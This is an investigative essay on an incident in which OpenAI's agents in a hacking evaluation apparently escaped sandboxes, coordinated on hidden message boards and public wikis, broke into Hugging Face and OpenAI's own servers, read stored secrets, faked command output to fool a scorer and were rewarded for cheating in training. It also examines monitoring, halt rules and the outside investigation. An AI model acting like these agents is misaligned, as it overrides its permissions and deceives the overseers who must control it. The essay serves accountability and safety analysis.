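- **July 10:** An agent found working Hugging Face credentials that somebody had left exposed online, and posted them on the message board.
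- **July 11:** At 04:38, agents got a Hugging Face server to hand over internal information. At 16:07 they ran their first command on one.
- **July 13:** Hugging Face cut the agents off. The same day, agents became administrators of OpenAI's Artifactory server again.
- **July 16:** Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems.
- **July 17:** OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, as a customer, to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data.
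- **July 19:** At 12:03, one of OpenAI's security tools raised an alert.

Neither OpenAI nor METR reports that anyone at the company noticed the agents' misbehavior between the restart and that alert. This isn't conclusive, since OpenAI says very little about what its staff were doing and METR wasn't examining the staff. OpenAI's July 17 call to Hugging Face is better evidence that the company didn't know its own agents were behind the break-in. If it had known, it would hardly have asked the victim whether its data was safe.

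Anyone who had looked through the part of the server where the agents left messages and files would have seen that something was wrong. In the first three hours of the main message board, 53 agents posted 1,188 messages. By the end of July 13, the agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. When OpenAI copied that part of the server on July 20, it held about 20 million entries, almost all of them by-products of agents trying to cheat or break out. METR looked at a sample of the entries that weren't messages, and its impression was that less than 5% came from ordinary use of the server.

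While this was happening, OpenAI also launched new batches of agents on July 10 and July 11, and many of them soon found the message board and joined the attack. The researchers who launched them were presumably just running the next part of the evaluation. Forlini (2026) concludes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate and failed to alert the researchers running the tests.

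It is less clear why the ordinary security tools didn't raise an alert. One of them had detected agents probing the network in June, so they were able to catch this kind of activity. The agents' internet traffic may not have stood out because it now went through Artifactory, a server that was allowed to go online, but this is only a guess. On July 9, network controls blocked an agent that had broken out of its sandbox and was trying to reach the internet. That is about as clear a warning as such controls can give, but OpenAI doesn't say whether they reported the attempt to anyone.

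### The monitoring that was not running

Chain-of-thought monitoring would have been the most direct way to notice the attack, but OpenAI was not running it on these evaluations.

OpenAI turned down other safeguards because they lower a model's score, but a monitor that reads the model's reasoning and alerts a person doesn't affect the score. In its first public statement about the incident, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) said it had deliberately left its deployment safeguards off because it was testing hacking skill. But in the same statement it said it needed to strengthen monitoring during internal testing, and it has never claimed that monitoring would have interfered with the testing.

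A monitor reading the agents' reasoning would have had plenty of evidence of what they were doing. On finding the message board, one agent wrote, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". Others wrote explicitly that Hugging Face was outside their task and that they would continue anyway. METR searched for agents disguising their reasoning to fool the evaluation's scoring system and found none, although some agents faked the recorded output of commands.

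Monitoring a hacking evaluation is difficult because the agents have been told to hack, so a monitor that looks for signs of hacking will go off all the time. The monitor needs to distinguish attacks on the practice target from attacks on other servers. OpenAI reports that its monitors were "very effective" at flagging activity related to the incident when it ran them on the records afterward, but it doesn't say how many false alarms they would have raised.

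OpenAI estimates that its present monitoring system, had it been running in July, would have caught the early activity and paged the security team "more than a day before models breached Hugging Face systems". This estimate calls for caution for a few reasons.

The estimate is for the system OpenAI had in late August, not the monitors it had in July. During the investigation, OpenAI adjusted its monitoring methods to catch the kinds of behavior seen in the incident. If the tested system includes those adjustments, it was partly looking for things OpenAI already knew were there, so it would naturally do well. The July monitors might have done worse, and OpenAI gives no figure for them.

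The estimate of "more than a day" would also hold if detection had been slow. The first Hugging Face server leaked internal information at 04:38 on July 11, so a page at 04:00 on July 10 would have come more than a day earlier. By then the agents would have been going online for two days, but the page would still have been useful because it would have come more than five hours before an agent posted the Hugging Face credentials.

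Someone would also have had to act on the alert. On June 27 a security tool worked as intended, but the people who responded advised letting the evaluation run. The same people, with the same habits, might have responded the same way to an alert on July 9 or 10. But that alert would have changed what OpenAI knew, and therefore how well Hawley's charge fits. If responders had read that agents were planning to break into another company and had left them running, the charge of recklessness would be hard to dispute.

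OpenAI also ran early experiments with its auto-review system on records from the incident. The system uses a second model to check an agent's riskier actions before they go ahead, and it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. Unlike a monitor, auto-review can also block actions, which could have affected the scores, but OpenAI could have set it to block only actions aimed at machines outside the test.

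I would put more weight on July 5 than on any of these estimates.

By then OpenAI was using a suitable tool elsewhere in the company and had just learned that agents in its evaluations could take over a server. Two days later it restarted those evaluations without the tool.

### The agents that stopped on July 12

At around 01:30 UTC on July 12, in the middle of the attack, a large share of the agents on the message board stopped running at the same moment, including all eleven that METR had identified as the attack's main coordinators. METR doesn't know why. The agents came from batches with different start times and hadn't been discussing a shared deadline, so METR thinks something outside them probably ended their runs before they had used up their budgets.

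If someone at OpenAI stopped the agents, that person may have seen something wrong, which would add to the evidence of what OpenAI knew. But staff could have ended the runs for ordinary reasons, such as cost or a need for the machines. A technical failure is just as plausible, because agents had been tampering with the machines they ran on and there had already been waves of unexplained resets in the preceding days. METR didn't examine the ends of these agents' transcripts, and OpenAI doesn't mention the stop in its technical report.

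OpenAI probably didn't stop the attack's coordinators deliberately. Anyone who understood the attack well enough to do that would surely have stopped the other agents too, but they kept attacking Hugging Face until July 13, and ExploitGym runs were still active on July 19. Between those dates, OpenAI asked Hugging Face about the break-in as though OpenAI had not been involved. OpenAI could settle the matter by checking what ended the coordinators' runs, and it's a little surprising that it hasn't published the answer.

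### How OpenAI found out

The July 19 alert concerned an attack on OpenAI's own research systems, not the one on Hugging Face. Agents had moved on to these systems, and a security tool detected unusual activity involving permissions linked to Artifactory. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and began stopping the runs at 17:37 UTC, about five and a half hours after the alert. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool.

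Missing the second takeover of Artifactory on July 13 had made this worse. The agents that carried out the takeover had left material for forging administrator credentials, and on July 19 an agent running on a different internal model found it and used it to make itself an administrator.

The connection to Hugging Face emerged on July 20, almost by accident. Responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored in an outside account, and they asked the company to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while dealing with its own break-in, and that the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server had turned up in its investigation.

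OpenAI's first statement made its detection of the attack sound better than it was. Right after describing how a model had managed to run commands on Hugging Face's servers, OpenAI wrote that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". The team did discover the attack on OpenAI's own systems, but it learned that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face when it exchanged information with that company, which had detected the intrusion and shut it down a week earlier.

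OpenAI's failure to connect its own agents to the Hugging Face attack within three days was a much smaller fault than restarting testing without monitoring. When Hugging Face announced on July 16 that an AI agent had attacked it, a suspicious person at OpenAI would have checked. The company was running tens of thousands of agents on hacking tasks, and less than two weeks earlier it had dealt with agents taking over one of its servers. But it believed the agents it was running had no way onto the internet, and the attacker could have been someone else's agent.

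### What counts as "after detecting"

The restart supports Hawley's charge. OpenAI had paused some evaluations after finding that agents under test had taken over one of its servers. Two days later it set agents running again on the same kind of tasks, before it understood what the earlier ones had been doing. It had made repairs during the pause, and they held against the particular flaw it had found. Hawley is right that the testing came after OpenAI detected rogue behavior, though "continued testing" is slightly unfair because OpenAI paused before restarting.

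Hawley's charge doesn't fit the period from July 8 to July 19. Agents were breaking into Hugging Face while OpenAI launched more of them, but there is no sign that anyone at the company knew. Hawley's dated points, at least those the press has quoted, stop at July 7, which makes his case stronger. OpenAI's failure after that date was not checking what its agents were doing, though it had had its best reason to check on July 5.

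## What did outside researchers find, and what could they not examine?

Outside researchers have worked out in detail what OpenAI's agents did between July 7 and July 13. They have learned very little about what OpenAI's staff knew, because the only team OpenAI gave access to had agreed not to examine how the company handled the incident. Other researchers, working without OpenAI's help, later found that its agents had been leaving each other messages on public websites since May. Their findings show the misbehavior was more widespread, but not that anyone at OpenAI had noticed it before the break-in.

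### Six days at OpenAI

The team consisted of Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, who work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood Research's chief scientist, who was on contract to METR. They agreed terms with OpenAI on July 29 and started that evening, expecting to need two days. OpenAI invited them back twice in August, for a total of six days. METR took no payment, but OpenAI gave the team free use of its models, worth about $400,000.

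The team got much better evidence on its later visits. At first it had about 80 transcripts (records of an agent's reasoning and actions) that OpenAI had selected, and then about 200 more. To check for gaps, the researchers took 15 messages about the attack from the message board and looked for the agents that had written them. They found only three. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity. It then searched for every agent that had used the main message board and gave the team 1,196 transcripts. With about 1,300 in total, the team could match nearly all of a new sample of 100 messages to an agent.

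The records for that week are good, but the team's reading of them is less reliable. Many transcripts were millions of words or word fragments long, and the researchers left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack. It made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding description, and GPT-5.6 Sol's write-up didn't make clear that this was deceptive. Another copy of the model, asked to review the case, suggested the first write-up might have been too harsh because other agents had approved the move. METR saw no sign that the model had lied to METR but could not rule that out.

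The figure of about 1,200 agents on the message board is probably sound because it matches the result of a plain text search. The figure of about 700 attackers depends on how GPT-5.6 Sol classified what each agent was doing, and METR gives it only as a rough estimate.

### What the agents knew

More than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began took part in it, some perhaps only briefly. In the samples of 10 to 30 transcripts that METR checked, agents often wrote that they knew they shouldn't. One reasoned, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." METR can't say from these samples how common such remarks were, but it saw no agent conclude that hacking Hugging Face was part of its task.

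A few agents held back. One decided the activity was malicious and stayed out of it. Another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to a dataset, on the grounds that it would manipulate a real person. METR also searched all the transcripts for agents that considered telling a human what was going on. It found between three and six, none of which told a human.

These findings rule out the possible defense that the agents misread a hacking test and thought Hugging Face was a permitted target. Hawley's word "rogue" is fair. But the agents' reasoning is evidence of what OpenAI understood only if someone at the company was reading it.

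Within hours of starting the message board, the agents had found a way to work out the correct answer to any task without doing it. They believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating, so they spent days looking for ways to deceive it. METR found that most of the agents it checked had joined the attack on Hugging Face at least partly to learn how the scorer worked. As far as METR knows, OpenAI was not using a scorer that read transcripts, and the agents could have got full marks by submitting the answers they already had.

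This helps OpenAI's case a little, because nobody approving the July 7 restart could have guessed that agents would attack another company to learn about a scorer that didn't exist. But it was much easier to foresee that they would try to get out again.

The agents' efforts to deceive the scorer also affected the records that people would later read. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, agents made the record differ from what happened. The cases METR found were small, obvious tests, and METR found only weak signs that agents wanted to deceive people. It can't rule out subtler tampering that it missed.

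### What the terms left out

METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, all about the models, their instructions and tasks, and the agents' behavior. OpenAI set the study period as June 26 to July 13. It told METR that agents first became administrators of Artifactory on June 26 and made their last meaningful attack on Hugging Face on July 13. Those dates are reasonable for studying the attack, but they start a month too late for studying ignored warnings, because an OpenAI team saw an agent on the message board around May 26.

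An earlier start date would not have been enough, because METR had agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or how well it investigated, and had almost no records from before the restart. The alert of June 27, the outage and the restart all fall within the period, but METR saw only one transcript from before OpenAI wiped the server on July 6, and no messages from between June 26 and that date.

OpenAI assured METR that it was not missing any critical steps from that gap. Yet according to OpenAI's technical report, two important events happened during the gap, the June 27 alert and the agents' first commands on the Artifactory server two days later. OpenAI may have meant only steps in the attack on Hugging Face, which would make the assurance easier to accept. Even so, METR could check little for itself about the weeks that matter most to Hawley.

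METR had described what a proper investigation would need just before it agreed to this one. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* sets out that proposal, which makes a useful comparison:

| What METR wanted for a full investigation | What it got |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol only. OpenAI had deactivated the main model and said its own researchers couldn't use it either |
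| Complete transcripts, or a way to reconstruct the events | Nearly complete transcripts for July 7 to 13, and one from before |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers about the agents and the data |
| Searches of training data for similar behavior | None. How the behavior arose in training was out of scope |
| Weeks or months | Six days at OpenAI, plus time spent writing elsewhere |

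METR had accepted in its proposal that a narrower first investigation could give the public basic facts sooner, and the narrower investigation did provide them. Even the full version would probably not have settled Hawley's charge, because METR designed it mainly to find out why models misbehave. To determine whether managers ignored a warning, an investigator would need emails, incident tickets and the record of who approved the restart. METR's findings therefore neither confirm nor refute that part of the charge.

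The outside researchers' findings do not confirm OpenAI's chronology. METR did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication and had agreed not to check the report's claims. Where the two accounts give the same date for an event before July 7, METR is often repeating what OpenAI told it.

Hawley complained that OpenAI had given the investigators too little information and too few resources. He is right about the information, at least for the weeks before and after the attack. His complaint about resources is weaker. OpenAI gave the team free use of its models and let it run them ten times faster than before, and METR describes the company as very forthcoming. But the team was short of time, and it was not allowed to investigate the questions most relevant to Hawley's charge.

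### "Since at least May 2026"

One footnote in METR's report bears closely on Hawley's charge. METR writes that several OpenAI researchers said the models involved had been making and using unauthorized message boards "since at least May 2026". That statement dates the models' behavior, but it doesn't show that the researchers knew about it in May.

But the date is when the models' behavior occurred, and the researchers were speaking in late July and August. METR had asked to talk to people investigating the incident, who by then had months of records to look through. Someone who first reads a May transcript in August can truthfully say that the behavior goes back to May. OpenAI's security staff gave the same history in their Black Hat talk, and they say they didn't know about the agents' messages in early July.

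Some of these researchers may still have known early. One might have been on the team that saw an agent on the message board in late May. METR doesn't report when any of them found out, though each of them could easily answer that question.

### The dispute over independence

OpenAI had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty, although METR had used more than a hundred in its private version, and it removed some details of how the main model was trained and used. The second cut matters more to Hawley's charge, because part of the case against OpenAI is that it had rewarded cheating in training. METR states that, apart from the cuts it points out, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. OpenAI also commented on the report's emphasis and tone, and METR made changes in response.

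The New York Times covered these terms in an article about watchdogs on "a short leash". The AI Now Institute, a policy research nonprofit, has excerpted the article. Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief scientist and a former OpenAI employee, told the Times that outsiders can get access to nuclear and aircraft systems even though those industries also care about their intellectual property. She sees no reason AI companies couldn't allow the same.

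Khlaaf's comparison is a good answer to OpenAI's reason for many of the cuts, which was to protect its intellectual property. It is less fair as a criticism of METR, because aviation and nuclear inspectors have a legal right of access, whereas METR could get access only if OpenAI invited it.

METR wrote in its report, before the Times article, that it appreciated OpenAI bringing it into a live investigation. In a summary on Redwood's website, the team called the exercise "an excellent precedent". METR wants companies to keep volunteering information about such incidents and fears that a harsh report could discourage them. It admits that this concern affected "judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, but stands by its conclusions.

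That is unusually candid for an investigator, and it gives critics much of their argument. METR needs good relations with the companies it studies. Still, its account of the agents is unflattering to OpenAI, and nothing suggests that it softened the main findings. The pressure would have been more troubling if METR had been judging OpenAI's managers, but it wasn't. If other companies offer the same terms after their own incidents, though, the public will learn what the agents did but will still have to rely on the companies' own accounts of what their staff knew.

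### The German wiki

On September 4, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen published *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*. They had been searching the internet for signs of unauthorized agents and, in late August, found them on DseWiki, a German site for programmers that anyone could edit. People had made only about 20 edits there in the previous decade, according to ICT Business' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub*. The researchers found roughly 18,000 posts from agents. Other counts range from 15,000 to 17,000, possibly because they use different definitions.

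The agents were apparently working on research questions with a time limit. OpenAI let them read the web but not post to it. The agents found a way to post on a public wiki, where they shared answers and advice on getting around OpenAI's restrictions and avoiding detection. They used 3,700 different names, according to *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki*.

Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, gives these dates from the research:

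- **May 11:** Agents posted test edits on a related wiki.
- **May 24:** They began posting on DseWiki.
- **June 2:** A human moderator noticed and started cleaning up.
- **June 16:** Activity surged, with about 13,000 edits over the next week.
- **June 22:** The edits stopped.
- **July 1 and 2:** Agents made a final burst of edits on a different topic.

No single clue in the posts proved that the agents were OpenAI's. About half used names that suggested a link to the company, but anyone could have chosen those names. About 98.5% of the agents' edits came from Microsoft's cloud service, which OpenAI and many others use. The researchers also noticed repeated visits to the site by OpenAI employees. Seetharaman and Satter broke the news in the Reuters story *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, with confirmation from two people familiar with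 the matter. OpenAI then acknowledged the episode as a misalignment incident (one in which a model departs from its instructions or safety rules), according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Agents Hijack Another Victim Website* (2026). That acknowledgment leaves little reason to doubt that the agents were OpenAI's.

Before publication, OpenAI had told Reuters that it couldn't respond to findings it hadn't seen. It also said the German activity was unrelated to Hugging Face and so would not have belonged in its report on that incident. Two people told Reuters that OpenAI officials had learned about the wiki weeks earlier and kept quiet. Four said that some OpenAI investigators had wanted to look into the wider pattern, but colleagues, including legal advisers, resisted. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged investigation. As Willison points out, this denial is narrow, since it doesn't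 address whether anyone else at the company resisted.

If OpenAI learned about the wiki a few weeks before September 4, it did so after the break-in. That timing would support a complaint about secrecy, but not Hawley's charge that OpenAI kept testing after detecting rogue behavior. Two details could change this conclusion.

The posts stopped suddenly on June 22, and Willison presumes that OpenAI shut the agents down. If staff did so because they had seen the posts, then OpenAI detected rogue behavior and acted on it nearly three weeks before agents broke into Hugging Face. But the agents' runs may just have ended, and the new edits in July suggest that nobody had blocked the agents' way of posting.

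The accounts also differ on when the employees visited. Seetharaman and Satter place the visits after the episode. CPO Magazine's *Security Researchers Say OpenAI Agents Took Over a German Message Board* places them after the agents began posting, which could mean as early as May. A visit in June would be strong evidence that somebody at OpenAI knew at the time. If the employees visited in August, they were probably there as part of the company's investigation. The site's server logs may show the dates.

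The only public evidence connecting the wiki with what OpenAI's internal team saw is that the team saw it around May 26, two days after the first posts on DseWiki. OpenAI described the internet access its team saw as "disallowed", which doesn't fit the agents on the wiki well because they had permission to read the web.

The wiki weakens the argument that agents misbehave this way only because a test tells them to hack. Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, told Reuters that such behavior may not be confined to cybersecurity tests. The wiki also makes OpenAI's monitoring look worse, because a volunteer moderator noticed the posts within nine days.

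### The other sites

The independent German researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Möller began looking for further sites that agents had used within hours of the wiki research coming out, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). By September 9, the date of Hawley's letter, six individuals or groups had looked for such sites. Satter and Seetharaman report in *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms* that all the investigators they spoke to put the number above ten. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a California nonprofit, counted 18 sites that agents had used between May and July, and Von Arx's group counted 23.

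Many of the sites were obscure, such as a chemistry wiki that a Massachusetts teacher set up in 2008, the personal websites of two Polish tech workers, and link shorteners run by Vanderbilt University and the University of Toronto. The investigators identified the agents mostly by finding text or usernames that had also appeared on the German wiki, or questions on the same odd subjects, such as cancer rates in Iowa. Some also traced activity to Microsoft's cloud.

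The evidence for any one of these sites is weaker than the evidence for DseWiki. Reuters could not verify every claim, and OpenAI didn't directly answer when asked how many sites its agents had used. OpenAI said its broader review was still under way and had not yet found anything as serious or as large as the Hugging Face attack. That may well be true, since Reuters describes the behavior on these sites as closer to spam than to hacking, but it doesn't deny that the agents used them. According to Fortune (2026), researchers think the agents responsible were a separate group from the one that attacked Hugging Face.

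METR had agreed not to examine whether the attack was part of a broader pattern of similar incidents. Within two weeks of its report, volunteers had found good evidence that unauthorized messaging, at least, was part of such a pattern. The volunteers' findings add to what OpenAI could have noticed before July, but they don't yet show that it noticed more than was already known. They support Senator Blumenthal's complaint that the misbehavior was wider than OpenAI had disclosed more than they support Hawley's charge.

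## What would a halt have required?

A halt could have ranged from ending one run, which on-call staff advised against on June 27, to shutting down every copy of IM1, which took OpenAI ten days in July. Ending one run needed little more than a decision. Larger halts needed someone to see that the problem went beyond that run, and some also needed tools that OpenAI was still building in late August. No published rule in force at the time clearly required a halt of any size.

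Keeping the agents switched off until mid-July would have prevented the July 11 break-in. A halt of a day or two, followed by the same repairs, might only have delayed it.

### What could OpenAI have stopped?

Hawley complains that OpenAI "let the evaluations continue", but much of the early misbehavior happened in training runs, and agents from training and evaluation runs shared one server. OpenAI could therefore have stopped several things. It hasn't said who could have ordered each halt in July, so the third column of the table is partly inference.

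| What OpenAI could have stopped | What staff had to know | Authority and tools | Work it would have stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run | That agents in this run had gone outside their permissions | The run's owner or the on-call staff, and a way to end one job | One set of results, which researchers could collect again later |
| ExploitGym everywhere | That other runs of the same evaluation carried the same risk | Someone above the individual researchers, a way to find every run, and a block on new ones | One measure of hacking skill, for every model under test |
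| All cybersecurity evaluations | That agents might do the same on other hacking tests | A manager over several teams, and an agreed list of the tests | Much of OpenAI's evidence about how well its models could hack |
| Everything that used Artifactory | That agents were meeting on the server and getting out through it | Security staff with the power to switch off a service other teams relied on | Any training or evaluation that needed software packages |
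| Training of IM1 | That training was rewarding the behavior | Research leaders, and monitoring good enough to show them the problem | Development of IM1 and of models built from it |
| Use of IM1 | That the model would behave this way wherever it ran | Senior leaders, and a record of every copy | Internal research with the model |

Keeping Artifactory offline would have been the easiest of the large halts, but it would also have disrupted the most work. OpenAI was able to take the server down within hours on July 5. But ordinary workloads also got their packages from it, so staff had good reason to want it back quickly.

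Withdrawing IM1 would have disrupted much less. OpenAI says only a few of its staff used the model and no product depended on it. But someone first had to conclude that the model was the problem, and most of what responders found in early July looked like a server problem.

OpenAI could also have made ExploitGym less likely to provoke misbehavior without halting the test. It let some agents reason at far greater length than its products allow, and it later found that agents with higher reasoning limits were more likely to join the message board. Lowering those limits and dropping the 198 tasks that no model had ever solved would both have helped. But OpenAI linked the high limits and the unsolved tasks to the misbehavior only after the attack, and low reasoning limits would have defeated the purpose of a test meant to find the limit of a model's skill.

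### How long did the July shutdown take?

OpenAI's response to the alert of July 19 is the only halt in this story with published times. It grew from one evaluation to a whole family of models:

- **July 19, 12:03 UTC:** A security tool raised the alert.
- **July 19, 17:37:** Responders began stopping the active ExploitGym runs.
- **July 20:** OpenAI blocked anyone from starting a new ExploitGym run.
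- **July 23:** Staff reported that they had shut down all work involving IM1's family of models and had locked away the models' weights, the files that a model runs from.
- **July 25:** OpenAI stopped all training and use of IM1 and of models derived from it.
- **July 29:** Staff found one more saved version from the same family still running, with little traffic, and shut it down.

Most of the damage inside OpenAI happened in the first five and a half hours. Agents began reading the company's stored secrets at 14:43, took control of the machine beneath their own at 15:59 and created an administrator account at 16:48. At 17:34, three minutes before responders began stopping the runs, agents finally solved a task the way the evaluation intended. OpenAI doesn't say how much of the delay was spent working out what the alert meant and how much was spent finding and ending the runs. That matters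 for judging what a halt required, because better tools would shorten only the second part.

On July 20, responders took measures that extended well beyond ExploitGym. They disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had made. They cut off the research sandboxes' access to Artifactory and later removed the server from that environment. They also temporarily blocked all outbound network access for work in the sandboxes.

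The entries for July 23 and July 25 seem to conflict. If staff had shut down all work involving the model family by July 23, OpenAI should have had no training or use of IM1 left to stop two days later. The later step may have affected only derived models, or the July 23 report may have overstated how much had been shut down. The stray version found on July 29 suggests that OpenAI didn't have a complete record of where these models were running, even after the whole company had spent a week working on the incident.

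An order on July 5 to stop using IM1 would therefore probably have missed one or two copies. It could still have worked, because OpenAI has reported no harm from the stray version and most of the danger came from the ExploitGym runs. OpenAI had begun shutting down those runs within six hours of an alert.

The later pauses were broader and more disruptive. OpenAI says in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), posted on August 18, that it paused its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that reached the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. When OpenAI published its technical report on August 26, its largest planned run was still on hold, ExploitGym was still disabled, and less risky cybersecurity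 evaluations needed separate clearance to resume.

OpenAI had already paused some evaluations by July 7, and the smallest cautious step available was to leave them paused for longer. That would not have required halting frontier research, which OpenAI describes as very costly.

### The 30-minute rule

Under a rule OpenAI described in August, the company pages its safety, security and research teams when monitoring detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary. It aims to send that alert within 30 minutes of detection. If the teams can't show conclusively within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. An agent could therefore keep going for about an hour after detection.

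On June 27, staff seem to have asked whether they had enough reason to stop the run, and decided they didn't. Under the new rule, they would need a strong reason to let it continue. If that rule had applied on July 19, the pause would have come at about 12:33, more than two hours before the agents reached the stored secrets.

OpenAI writes that teams are "expected" to pause, which is softer than requiring it, and the rule covers only the most severe alerts. Its effect also depends on what counts as a false alarm. Someone who traces a network scan to a hacking test might call the alarm false because agents in a hacking test are supposed to hack. On-call staff may have reasoned that way in June. The rule would have changed their advice only if it made clear that an alarm can be real even when staff can explain what triggered it.

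OpenAI estimates that monitoring on this scale adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the monitored work. Detectors that look at a model's internal activity run on every piece of text it produces and pass anything suspicious to slower automated investigators. OpenAI now requires this system for all reinforcement learning training and all evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. Under that requirement, it would have monitored the July evaluations.

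OpenAI had not finished the rest of the plan by August 26. In its technical report, OpenAI says it was still developing a tool to find and halt evaluations across the company by type of work, agent or test, and a way to end an evaluation automatically when nobody answers a page. It had not yet settled which behaviors staff must escalate, or who decides whether to pause or restart work. These measures would have helped most with the larger halts. To stop ExploitGym everywhere, a responder must be able to find every run, and someone must have the power to overrule the researchers who started them.

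OpenAI seems to have carried out a second, broader halt in September. SnipVote's *OpenAI pauses training of its 'most capable models'* (2026) consists of AI-written summaries of a story in The Verge. According to one summary, OpenAI had paused all training, evaluation and tool use involving its top models since September 20, after a model in a sandbox got onto the internet. The summaries are weak evidence for the details, but OpenAI's October 23 post, *Securing our frontier model training environment*, has a section on resuming frontier training, which is consistent with an earlier halt.

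By the time of that post, OpenAI had moved training and evaluation to offline environments and had its strongest models attack them. The results it lists include escapes from hardened virtual machines, new routes to the internet and communication between tasks that were meant to be isolated. The sandboxes that replaced the July ones therefore also had flaws, though this time OpenAI was looking for them. It is less clear whether the company has finished the halt tools and the rules on who decides to use them.

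### What if OpenAI had stopped earlier?

One way to judge the three occasions when staff knew something was wrong is to apply the 30-minute rule. This test favors Hawley, because OpenAI wrote the rule after learning the outcome.

Around May 26, about 46 days before the break-in, a team noticed an agent on the message board and on the internet. OpenAI wrote the rule for automated alerts, but the escalation plan it was drafting in August also covers misbehavior that employees notice themselves. Under the rule, the team would have had to pause whatever the agent was doing, probably a training run, because the internet access was real and nobody could have shown that the alarm was false.

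OpenAI is unlikely to have kept that run paused for 46 days, so the benefit would have come from whatever staff learned during the pause. Anyone tracing the internet access might well have found the notes on Artifactory, along with a shared login that let agents write files they had no need to write. Removing that permission early would have closed the original message board before most of June's activity, and IM1 would have done less of its training while the board was open. This was the only one of the three occasions when a halt could have substantially changed the model as well as the server.

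It is also the least certain. In July, agents built a message board with almost no permissions, so they might have found another way to communicate in June. A team that treated the sighting as a fault in one run might also have restarted that run without checking the server.

The June 27 alert came 14 days before the break-in. Agents were in fact probing the network, so the alarm was still accurate after the activity was traced to ExploitGym. On a strict reading of the rule, the run should have stopped. But stopping that run alone would have left the agents' administrator accounts in place, and agents from other runs could still have used the server. A closer look, like the one responders took on July 5, would probably have uncovered those accounts, which agents had created the evening before the alert.

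But stopping sooner would have done little good if OpenAI had restarted as quickly as it did in July and its repair had missed the same things. In July, it restarted its evaluations about two days after opening the security incident, and agents were extracting confidential data from Hugging Face a little over three days after the restart. The same sequence starting on June 27 would have put the break-in at about July 2, nine days earlier than it happened. This timeline is only an illustration, since the agents also needed some luck to find working Hugging Face credentials.

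On July 5, OpenAI had a little over five days left. It could not have dismissed a server takeover as a false alarm after a half-hour check, and it did pause some evaluations. The published rule would have added little, because it covers when to stop but not when to resume.

The restart, at about 21:00 UTC on July 7, left three days and eight hours. If OpenAI had held the evaluations back until a monitor was reading the agents' reasoning, it could have caught them going online about three hours into the first runs. Under the rule, a page in the early hours of July 8 would then have led to a pause before any agent had found the Hugging Face credentials.

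OpenAI already had such monitors elsewhere, so extending them to a single evaluation might have taken days. But it took until mid-August to require them for all training and evaluation that used tools, and OpenAI moved staff from other work to do so. A fair guess is that a halt in July would have lasted one or two weeks and delayed a set of test scores.

| When OpenAI could have halted | Time left before the break-in | What the rule would have paused | What that would probably have prevented |
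|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | About 46 days | One run, probably training | Much of the original message board, if staff traced the problem to the server |
| June 27 | 14 days | One ExploitGym run | Little on its own. A search of the server might have ended the agents' takeover eight days sooner |
| July 5 to 7 | Between three and five and a half days | Evaluations that OpenAI had partly paused already | The break-in, if OpenAI had waited for monitoring before it restarted |

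### Would stopping the evaluations have been enough?

Stopping the evaluations would probably have prevented the July 11 break-in, because agents carried it out while taking evaluations. It would have done much less to address why the agents behaved as they did, since some of the causes came from training.

IM1 had trained while the first message board was up, and OpenAI had sometimes rewarded it for cheating. In one case, an agent had to rebuild a piece of software without seeing the original. It could send test inputs to a hidden copy and compare the results. The agent found a flaw in that setup, got hold of the hidden program and received a high reward for submitting an exact copy. It had considered whether this was allowed, then wrote, in reasoning that OpenAI published, "We just need solve. Fine."

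OpenAI says this was part of a pattern. During one training run that contributed to IM1, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and tested the limits of their tools, most often when the tools they expected were missing or broken. OpenAI tries to fix faulty tasks, but there are so many that it always misses some, and each one gives an agent a chance to learn that getting around the rules is rewarded.

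The improvised messaging may have been a side effect of deliberate training. OpenAI teaches its models to work together through an official collaboration tool, and it believes the habit spread to settings where the tool was switched off. If that's right, removing Artifactory would have left the habit in place, and the model would have looked for other agents somewhere else.

All of this evidence comes from OpenAI, which searched old records with monitors it had tuned to find this kind of behavior. It published trends for part of one training run, without the underlying data, and METR's terms kept the outside investigators from examining the question. OpenAI says only that the rewards "may have contributed" to what IM1 did in the evaluations. Still, the main finding is probably sound, because a company gains little by announcing that it rewarded its model for cheating.

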